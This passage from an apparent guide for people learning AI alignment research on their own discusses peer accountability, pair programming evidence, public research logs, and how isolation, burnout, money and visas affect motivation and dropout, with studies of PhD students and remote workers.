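In a commitment contract, a learner hands over money and loses it if she misses a goal. The lottery trial is only indirect evidence about such contracts, because its students could win money but not lose any. It does suggest that people do whatever the payment depends on. If the engineer gives her partner $100 and forfeits $25 for every week in which she doesn't run an experiment, she will probably run experiments, including pointless ones on Sunday night just to keep her money. Staking money on a result would be a mistake, because a fine for scoring below 70 percent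 would give her a financial reason to stop looking for bugs.

### Two people at one keyboard

Research on pair programming gives some idea of how well peers catch mistakes. Two programmers share one screen, and one types while the other reads along and comments. In their meta-analysis, Hannay, Dyba and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of pair programming*, found that pairs wrote slightly better code than people working alone and finished moderately sooner, but used moderately more working time in total. For example, if a pair finishes in 70 percent of the time one person needs, the cost is

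2 × 0.7 = 1.4

times as many working hours. Results varied a lot between experiments, and Hannay and colleagues saw signs that studies with unfavorable results had gone unpublished.

Pairing also involves a tradeoff that the averages don't show. Pairs finished simple tasks faster but wrote noticeably worse code. On complex tasks, they wrote better code but needed much more total effort. So the engineer should rename files alone, but she might ask someone to work with her for an hour when she writes the code that splits her statements into training and test data.

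Students seem to benefit as well. *Empirical studies of pair programming for CS/SE teaching in higher education*, a review of 74 papers, found that students in pairs got better grades on assignments and were more satisfied than those who worked alone. Skill level mattered most among 14 factors that might affect how well a pair works.

Unlike an assignment, however, a research project has no marking scheme. Learners may be able to apply a clear standard to each other's work, but they can't supply one they don't have. Even experienced safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are good, so a beginner's opinion of whether truth probes matter is of very little use. But the same beginner can reliably answer "Does any city appear in both files?" or "Does the report say how many layers you tried?", so the engineer should give her partner a list of such questions.

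### When two beginners share a mistake

A LessWrong user who proposed a study group for AI safety expected pairs to learn much faster than individuals, because each person would make different mistakes. This is a good argument for slips such as loading the wrong file, which any careful reader may notice, but it fails for gaps in knowledge that both people share. If neither knows that reworded versions of a fact can end up in both the training and test data, both will approve a random split.

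Suppose half of the flaws the engineer overlooks are slips and half are gaps. Any careful partner catches 60 percent of the slips. A partner who took the same course knows about only 5 percent of what she doesn't, and one from another field knows about 40 percent (all of these numbers are invented). The share of her overlooked flaws that each would catch is

same background: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 33 percent

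different background: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 50 percent

Beginners are especially likely to share gaps if they learned from the same curriculum, copied the same example code or asked the same AI model. They can also create a shared error by talking too soon. If the engineer explains why her split is fine before her partner looks at it, the partner may adopt her reasoning along with her conclusion. Their agreement is then hardly more informative than one opinion, though it will make both more confident.

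A good partner for a software engineer is someone who has analyzed data for a living, for example in medicine or psychology. That person may never have seen a language model's activations but will probably ask how the engineer chose her test set.

### Is a collaborator worth 80 percent of a mentor?

The independent researcher who had a security paper accepted at a workshop in 2026 makes a much stronger claim for peers, estimating that explaining one's thinking to an invested collaborator provides about 80 percent of the calibration a mentor normally would. The researcher considers working alone a serious mistake.

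The figure is one person's impression, and the researcher's own record doesn't support it well. The researcher expected the accepted paper to be rejected, even though it had a second independent author, but one forecast doesn't refute the claim either. The two peers also didn't manage entirely by themselves, because the researcher got strategic advice from people in other fields. The researcher says that beginners do need someone knowledgeable to correct their thinking.

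The claim could be tested. A learner would forecast the results of her experiments alone, then again after talking to a peer, and again after talking to a mentor. If her average Brier scores were 0.25, 0.21 and 0.20, the peer would have supplied

(0.25 − 0.21) / (0.25 − 0.20) = 80 percent

of the mentor's improvement. She would need a lot of forecasts to measure such small differences, and the answer would probably depend on the question. A peer who asks "Why do you believe that?" can stop her from being sure of a result she can't explain. A peer is much less likely to know that another team tried the idea two years ago and abandoned it.

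### Working together, step by step

A weekly call is mainly useful for keeping two people at work. Each person sets up to three goals for the week that depend only on their own actions, such as "run the probe on 200 lengthened statements by Thursday". They start the call by marking each of last week's goals as done or not done and showing the plot, file or text that proves it. They then spend ten minutes on whatever blocked them and write the next list before hanging up. Half an hour is enough. If someone misses the same goal twice, they should make it smaller or drop it.

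Catching mistakes requires a different meeting, in which the partner has to object. The engineer sends her one-page summary the day before. Her partner writes down the three most likely reasons the claim could be false before hearing any explanation. On the call, the partner reads them out, and the engineer may ask questions but not argue. Together they choose the objection that would most weaken the claim and design the smallest test of it. She reports the result the following week. Friends are usually reluctant to criticize, so it helps to make objecting part of the partner's job. They should take turns, since looking for flaws in someone else's work is good practice for finding them in one's own.

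When they swap code, the engineer can ask her partner to write a separate scoring script rather than just read hers. She sends the saved activations, the labels and a written description of how to compute the score. The partner writes the script without looking at hers, and they compare the two results for each statement. If the results differ on 9 of 200 statements, at least one script is wrong or the description is ambiguous. This check can't expose a flaw in the design, because the scripts should match even if she clearly described a bad procedure. They also shouldn't have the same AI model write both scripts.

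Silent co-working is the least demanding arrangement. Two or more people join a video call, say in one sentence what they will do, work without talking for 50 minutes, and then say what they did. This may get the engineer to her desk on a Tuesday evening after work, but the others can't catch her mistakes because nobody looks at anyone else's screen.

### Groups in alignment, and why they end

Alignment organizations use some of these arrangements even for experienced researchers. MATS runs a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with a substantial body of work, and its plan for each new resident can include a peer accountability partner. This shows that the organizers expect partners to be useful, but not that they have measured the effect.

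When the LessWrong user proposed the study group, another replied that social commitment can help people start but that they should quickly learn to do without it. The critic argued that the field needs people who motivate themselves, and that a mentor who takes on anyone who doesn't gains an obligation rather than an ally. The proposer answered that even self-starters stall on difficult technical material, and suggested that three pairs of learners share their findings, so that no expert had to look after them. The critic's point about mentors doesn't really apply to peers, who get as much help as they give.

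Members who stay quiet also get little from a group. One participant in an introductory AI safety course later wished for stronger accountability, and wished they had spoken up more in discussions, because speaking up would have given them chances to be wrong.

Course groups normally end when the course does, which may be when a learner starts her own project and needs other people most. The independent security researcher knows about a dozen people who took courses from BlueDot, a provider of introductory AI safety courses, and very few of them went on to publish peer-reviewed technical work. Members can keep a group going by arranging the next meeting before the last class. The AI Safety Camp team continued after its program ended, though one member later regretted it.

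Pairs are fragile for a simpler reason. Suppose each person has a 5 percent chance of quitting in any week. The chance that both members of a pair are still there after 12 weeks is

0.95²⁴ = 29 percent

In a group of four, each member has a 0.95¹² = 54 percent chance of staying, so the chance that at least two remain is

1 − 0.46⁴ − 4 × 0.54 × 0.46³ = 75 percent

People often leave because others have, so departures aren't independent. Even so, four people who meet every week and pair up to read each other's code are more likely to last until spring than two are. It also helps to agree on an end date, such as 12 weeks, when each person can leave without apologizing or sign up again.

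### A public log

A public log is a regularly updated public record of what a learner planned, did and found. It can survive the loss of a partner, and it lets a stranger see how she works. An entry might read:

> In week 6, I planned to test whether length explains the probe's drop to 61 percent on negated statements. The probe still gets 93 percent on lengthened plain statements, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. I lost Tuesday to a script that dropped half the data. I've done 41 runs so far, all in the linked file. Next, I'll rewrite 50 negations by a different method.

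The failures and the number of runs are the most valuable parts of the entry, and the engineer can take both from the list of runs she already keeps. She should write the entry after the work, so that any recognition she gets is for something she has done.

A log can also distort the work. A week that produces five short posts about new papers looks more productive than one spent discovering that an earlier result came from leaked data, which produces a single embarrassing paragraph. If readers reward the posts, she will be tempted to write more of them. Harkin and colleagues found that monitoring a behavior mostly produces more of it, so this could happen even if she isn't vain. She can reduce the temptation by publishing on a fixed day, ignoring view counts, and opening each entry with the hardest question she worked on, even if she got nowhere.

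A public claim may also be harder to give up. Gollwitzer and colleagues describe research suggesting that public commitments work partly because people want to act consistently with what they have said. That helps if she has said she will run a control, but it may make her reluctant to drop a claim that her probe detects truth. So she should commit in public to questions and tests, and put a probability on any conclusion. If she writes "I'm 60 percent confident that this isn't just wording", she can more easily lower that to 20 percent the following week.

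Few readers will check the log's code or data, so it doesn't replace a partner whose job is to raise objections. If the engineer has only two hours a week for other people, she could spend half an hour on the weekly call, an hour trading objections or reviewing swapped code, and the remaining half hour on the log.

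## What does isolation do to motivation, and who gives up?

Even with a weekly call and a partner who reads her code, the engineer does nearly all her research alone. Some people like working that way. Social Science Space's *The Loneliness of the Long-Suffering Researcher* (2019) distinguishes solitude, which is being alone and finding it fulfilling, from isolation, which is feeling separated from others without having chosen it. In a UK survey it cites, 46 percent of researchers and 64 percent of PhD candidates felt lonely at work.

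Loneliness is the distress people feel over the gap between the connection they want and the connection they have, according to the US surgeon general's definition, which the Harvard Graduate School of Education quotes. Most researchers use "social isolation" to mean something an outsider could count, such as how few people someone talks to in a week. Professional isolation means having little contact with people who do the same kind of work.

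Suppose the engineer lives with her family and spends her days with a friendly software team, but knows nobody who could explain what a probe is. She is isolated professionally but not socially, and may not be lonely at all. Seeing friends won't improve her experiment. Someone who goes days without a real conversation has a different problem, which a technical chat server won't do much to fix. Friends can even make the engineer lonelier if they don't share her worry about AI. One writer on the EA Forum describes playing down the subject or changing it with friends, then feeling guilty.

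### How motivation wears down

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue in their self-determination theory that motivation lasts when an activity satisfies three needs: relatedness (feeling connected to others), competence (feeling able to do the task) and autonomy (acting for reasons you agree with). A solo learner usually has plenty of autonomy but may lack the other two.

Working alone reduces relatedness. Nobody notices when the engineer skips a Tuesday evening, or is pleased for her when a plot finally comes out clean. The researcher in *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* valued shared projects because not wanting to look stupid or lazy was an easy source of motivation. That gets people to work, but according to the theory, motivation from shame or guilt should last less well than motivation from interest.

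People feel less competent when they see no signs of progress. At her job, the engineer closes several tickets a week. At home, three weeks of work may end with a probe that scores 61 percent, and she can't tell whether she has learned something or wasted the time. If she then expects less from the next evening, she will probably put less effort into it and have even fewer results to encourage her.

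A lack of structure makes this worse. According to the theory, clear expectations and a reachable next step support competence and need not reduce autonomy. A solo learner has to choose the next step herself, often in the evening after a day of other decisions. An independent researcher in London, who had spent nine months building skills and a few more on research, found it hard to know whether to stick with an idea or try another. *My first year in AI alignment*, by a software engineer who moved into research during 2022, suggests that many independent researchers lack structure or information.

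Nobody seems to have tested this theory on people learning alignment, and it can't predict which loss will hurt a particular person most. It does suggest looking for what each person is missing. Someone who has friends but no sense of progress probably needs smaller experiments more than another social event.

### Evidence from doctoral students

PhD students, who also spend years on uncertain projects, are the closest group that researchers have studied well. Levecque, Anseel and colleagues surveyed 3,659 of them in Flanders, Belgium, for *Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students* (2017). On a 12-question screening test, 32 percent reported at least four symptoms, such as constant strain or losing sleep over worries, which put them at risk of a common psychiatric disorder, especially depression. That rate was 2.43 times the rate among highly educated people in the general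 population.

Students whose supervisors left them largely alone had slightly more symptoms. Each extra point on a scale of "laissez-faire" supervision went with 8 percent higher odds of having at least two symptoms. Since 51 percent of all the students had that many, one extra point would change the figures to about

odds = (0.51 / 0.49) × 1.084 = 1.128

share = 1.128 / 2.128 = 53 percent

For four or more symptoms, the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Conflict between work and family had a much stronger link and accounted for about a third of what the statistical model could explain. That conflict may matter more for the engineer than her lack of a supervisor, because she does her research when her family is at home.

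The model didn't include isolation, so the study can't show how much it matters. Levecque and colleagues also surveyed each student only once. They point out that students who already feel bad may judge their surroundings more harshly, which would produce the same pattern even if supervision had no effect.

Swedish researchers have since followed people over time. Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues (2024), in *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared*, used medical records to compare 3,407 PhD students with people who had finished a master's degree and gone no further. In a given year, 6.7 percent of the PhD students had a diagnosis of depression or received medication for it, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. The researchers then calculated

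effect = change among PhD students − change among their peers

from the four years before the PhD to the four years after it began. The effect was 1.1 percentage points, so the whole gap appeared after the students started. This is better evidence that PhD study itself causes harm, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

The Swedish rate is far below the 24 percent that an earlier meta-analysis of surveys had found. Records miss people who never see a doctor, while questionnaires pick up people whom a doctor would not diagnose. Keloharju and colleagues adjusted for the different measures (a factor of 1.2) and for the way treatment varies with age (1.29):

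6.7 × 1.2 × 1.29 = 10.4 percent

This is still less than half the survey figure. *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students* (2025) reports that 46.5 percent of 1,265 students in Barcelona scored above the cutoff for symptoms of depression, but by this reasoning far fewer would have a diagnosis.

*The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) examined prescriptions for every PhD student in Sweden. Before the PhD, the students used psychiatric medication about as often as similar people with a master's degree. By the fifth year their use had risen by 40 percent, and it fell notably afterwards, when most of them graduated. The increase appeared in most fields, though not in medicine and health sciences. *Sharp increase in psychiatric medication among PhD students* (Oscarsson) reports that the researchers don't yet know the cause and hope to study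 it. Isolation is one possible cause, along with deadlines and uncertain job prospects.

All these students had supervisors, and most PhD students in Sweden and Flanders have a salary or scholarship. A solo learner has no thesis deadline, but she may have no income from her research and nobody who is obliged to read it. The Swedish figures therefore can't predict her risk, but they do show that belonging to an institution doesn't protect people from the strain of research.

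### Does more contact with a supervisor help?

Nature's 2025 survey of PhD students suggests that the quality of supervision matters more than the amount of time. *How does supervisor support shape PhD students' learning experience?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 3,785 students in 107 countries. Students who spent more time with their supervisors were more satisfied with their PhD, but the link became weak and unstable once the researchers accounted for how students rated the relationship, the research guidance and the career support.

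Contact time may still matter. Meeting often may be what gives a student a good relationship with her supervisor, and an analysis that holds the relationship constant would hide that benefit. The students also chose to take part, and they rated both their supervision and their satisfaction, so a bad week could have lowered all the scores at once. The result is mildly encouraging for a solo learner, because one useful conversation a month with someone who understands the experiment may help more than weekly chats that never discuss it.

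Poor supervision is also associated with thoughts of leaving. *Factors related to dropout intention of medical college postgraduates in China* (2025) found that students' intention to drop out was linked to their interaction with their tutors, their distress, and their confidence in their academic ability. *Narratives of quitting and quests for teaching reform* (2026) cites research in which doctoral students who had made more progress in their courses and published more papers were less likely to consider quitting. This fits the idea that signs of progress sustain motivation, but more capable students may both publish more and have less reason to leave. Li and colleagues cite a study in which too little contact with a supervisor was associated with a higher risk of interrupting the PhD, although poor mental health was a stronger risk factor.

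### Trials of remote work

Experiments on remote work can separate the effect of working away from colleagues from the traits of people who choose it. In a study published in 2015, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues randomly assigned 249 volunteers from the call center of Ctrip, a Chinese travel company, to work at home four days a week or stay in the office. Over nine months, the home workers' performance rose by 13 percent, and they quit half as often as the office workers. When the company then let them all choose again, over half switched, and loneliness was a common reason for preferring the office.

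In 2024, Bloom, Han and Liang published a later trial at the same company, in which 1,612 employees either came in every day or worked from home two days a week. Quitting fell by a third among those with days at home, and the researchers found no effect on performance. Working away from colleagues therefore doesn't necessarily make people give up, and may make them less likely to quit if it spares them a commute.

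These workers still had a manager, a salary and clear tasks, which a solo learner lacks. Software engineers at a large US company are a closer comparison. The economists Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that engineers who worked in the same building as all their teammates got about a fifth more comments on their code than those with teammates a few blocks away. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed during the pandemic. The engineers who sat together also wrote less code, especially the senior ones, because giving feedback takes time. So a beginner at home may get more done in a week but miss the comments that would have improved the work.

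### What people in the field report

An organizer in Australia and New Zealand surveyed 37 people who worked in AI safety or hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 14 said they had often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing this career, and 12 said they sometimes had. People in technical work rated a lack of mentorship as their largest obstacle, at 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. They rated a lack of feedback at 2.5, compared with 1.2 for people in governance. The sample is small and comes from a region with few local jobs, but more than half of the respondents were still trying to enter the field, which makes the survey unusually relevant here.

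A larger survey covers about 80 people, most of them employed, who work on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, a site that publishes psychological tools, presented the results in an interview, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026).

| Experience | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
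| Impostor feelings | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |

Greenberg explains in the 80,000 Hours interview transcript that the number of answers varied from about 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people stopped partway. Most respondents were between 25 and 45, and few appeared to have a clinical disorder.

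The survey was also an open invitation. Clearer Thinking asked for volunteers to answer questions about psychological challenges, which probably attracted people who had some. Suppose people who had considered leaving were twice as likely to respond as those who hadn't. If their true share is *p*, then

2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 0.45

which gives *p* = 0.29. The bias could also go the other way, because the most exhausted people may ignore surveys, and those who left the field may never have seen the invitation, even though it included them.

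The figures also can't show that worrying about AI is to blame. In a Nature survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51 percent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems. Postdoctoral work and alignment research both involve ambitious people, temporary positions and work that never feels finished.

### Burnout in a full office

Loneliness ranks low in Greenberg's survey, and people can burn out even with colleagues around them. One participant in a residency at Constellation, the research center that runs Astra, described a fair amount of burnout there in summer 2026. Another resident arrived well connected and almost certain about a career in AI safety, burned out quickly, and moved back toward a more conventional path. The burnout seemed to have causes besides workload. This person already had trouble separating work from private life, and in the San Francisco Bay Area the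 lunches, housemates and evening events were all connected to AI safety.

A senior program manager suggested to the participant that high moral stakes make it hard to stop working, even for people who don't work the longest hours. Having colleagues didn't guarantee good supervision. Several residents were surprised by unclear expectations and poor communication from the senior people they worked with.

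These observations suggest that isolation and immersion cause different kinds of harm, though they come from one intense summer and some of the residents felt isolated too. A person working alone may stop because her work doesn't seem to matter to anyone, while a person immersed in the field may stop because she never gets a rest from it. Both might say they have lost motivation, but the isolated learner could use a colleague, while the immersed one may need a friend outside the field.

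A solo learner can have both problems. The engineer may have nobody to discuss her probe with and still read AI news in bed until one in the morning. Greenberg recommends choosing a few trusted sources and checking them at set times, since most updates only revive a fear the reader already had.

### Remedies for loneliness

*A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) combined 20 randomized trials. The average improvement was small (d = 0.20), so a typical participant ended up less lonely than about 58 percent of the comparison group. Four of the trials helped people change how they thought about others, for example by questioning the expectation that others would reject them. The average effect in those four was 0.60, which left a typical participant less lonely than about 73 percent of the comparison group. Trials that only gave people more opportunities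 to meet had almost no effect.

The larger figure is uncertain because it comes from only four trials, and few participants resembled someone learning to do research. Even so, the evidence is a reason not to expect that joining another chat server will cure loneliness. It may still help with professional isolation, because someone there can answer a question about code.

In Greenberg's survey, people who had tried therapy, medication, or talking with friends and family were especially likely to say these were among the most helpful things. Some also found that starting concrete work reduced their anxiety. Nobody assigned these remedies at random, so the people who chose them might have improved without them. The same problem affects an estimate from an organization that offers free group programs using cognitive behavioral therapy. Based on its earlier groups, it thinks the programs may add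 four to eight productive hours a week.

The engineer can run a small trial on herself. She divides eight weeks into four pairs and tosses a coin to decide in which week of each pair she spends two evenings working beside other people. Every Sunday she rates from 1 to 10 how much she wants to continue. If company makes no difference and there are no ties, the weeks with company will win all four pairs with probability

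0.5⁴ = 6 percent

The coin matters because she would otherwise seek company in her worst weeks, and the week after a very bad one is usually better whatever she does. She still knows which weeks include company, so her expectations could affect the ratings. If low mood or poor sleep persists, she should see a doctor instead of waiting for the trial to end.

### Who gives up

Many people leave research even with a supervisor. Levecque and colleagues cite PhD dropout rates of 30 to 50 percent, depending on the field and country. Nobody seems to have tracked solo alignment learners from their first month, so no comparable rate exists for them.

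The most direct account of people quitting comes from the independent security researcher whose friends from BlueDot courses mostly never published. Many of them applied to programs such as MATS, and none got in. All of them wanted to do more for the field, but said they had given up on research because they lacked mentorship and guidance.

We can't infer a general rate from a dozen friends of one person. Publication is also a narrow measure of success for an introductory course, since a graduate might work in policy, build tools for researchers or reasonably decide that the field isn't for her. A shortage of mentors is a plausible explanation, though people may find it easier to blame that than a loss of interest.

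Figures from selective programs look much better. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni remain in AI safety, though that can include people moving from one temporary grant to the next. In one follow-up of 18 people, five months after an extension of the program, a third were doing independent research, 22 percent were in PhD programs and 17 percent were unemployed. All these people had passed a demanding selection and worked with a mentor, so their outcomes are weak evidence of how someone MATS rejected would fare.

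People who stay write most of the public accounts. Suppose 1,000 people start and 100 are still working on alignment two years later. If 30 percent of those who stay write about it, but only 3 percent of those who leave do, then

accounts by people who stayed = 0.30 × 100 = 30

accounts by people who left = 0.03 × 900 = 27

A reader would find slightly more accounts by people who stayed, even though nine out of ten had left. The accounts also can't show whether persistence works. Everyone who succeeded had to keep going until they did, so every success story includes persistence, even if most people who persisted just as long didn't succeed.

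*I'm leaving AI alignment*, from 2020, is a rare account by someone who stopped. Its writer says that people treated him well, blames nobody else, and urges others to stay. He does not sound like a lonely person losing heart, and his emphasis on funding suggests that company would not have been enough to keep him in the field.

### Money, visas and good reasons to leave

A lack of money can end a project that is going well. After the first month of the two-month trial, the independent researcher wanted to continue and applied for a grant. The application failed, so the researcher signed up to deliver food to pay the rent and planned to enter a competition for prize money. Another learner, a 36-year-old software engineer who had lost a job, started with a severance payment and savings. If the first gives up and the second doesn't, the reason may be money rather than talent or commitment.

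A foreigner may face a stricter deadline, because in many countries the right to stay depends on a job or a university place, and independent study provides neither. Moving also takes time away from research. The software developer who began retraining in 2022 emigrated that summer, after the war in Ukraine began, while trying to learn a new field from papers in a second language. The developer received a stipend for a training program but had no stable income.

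Leaving can be a good decision even for someone who could have succeeded. The engineer might much prefer building tools to asking research questions, and an alignment team may need an engineer more than another beginner working on probes. She might also need a salary or want her evenings back. One essay for anxious newcomers advises against rushing into alignment research because of stress, and notes that they can support the work in less direct roles.

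Loneliness makes these reasons hard to judge because it can make good work feel pointless. Before deciding, the engineer could supply the missing condition for a month, for example by joining somebody else's project. If she enjoys the work again, her difficulty was probably with working alone. If she still dreads starting work despite good company and clear tasks, the work itself may not suit her.

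Someone studying alone should set her conditions for stopping during an ordinary week, not on the evening after a rejection. She might decide to stop if her savings would cover only six more months, or if she hasn't looked forward to a research evening for two months. She can also take a job first and reconsider alignment in a year, when her code and notes will still be there.
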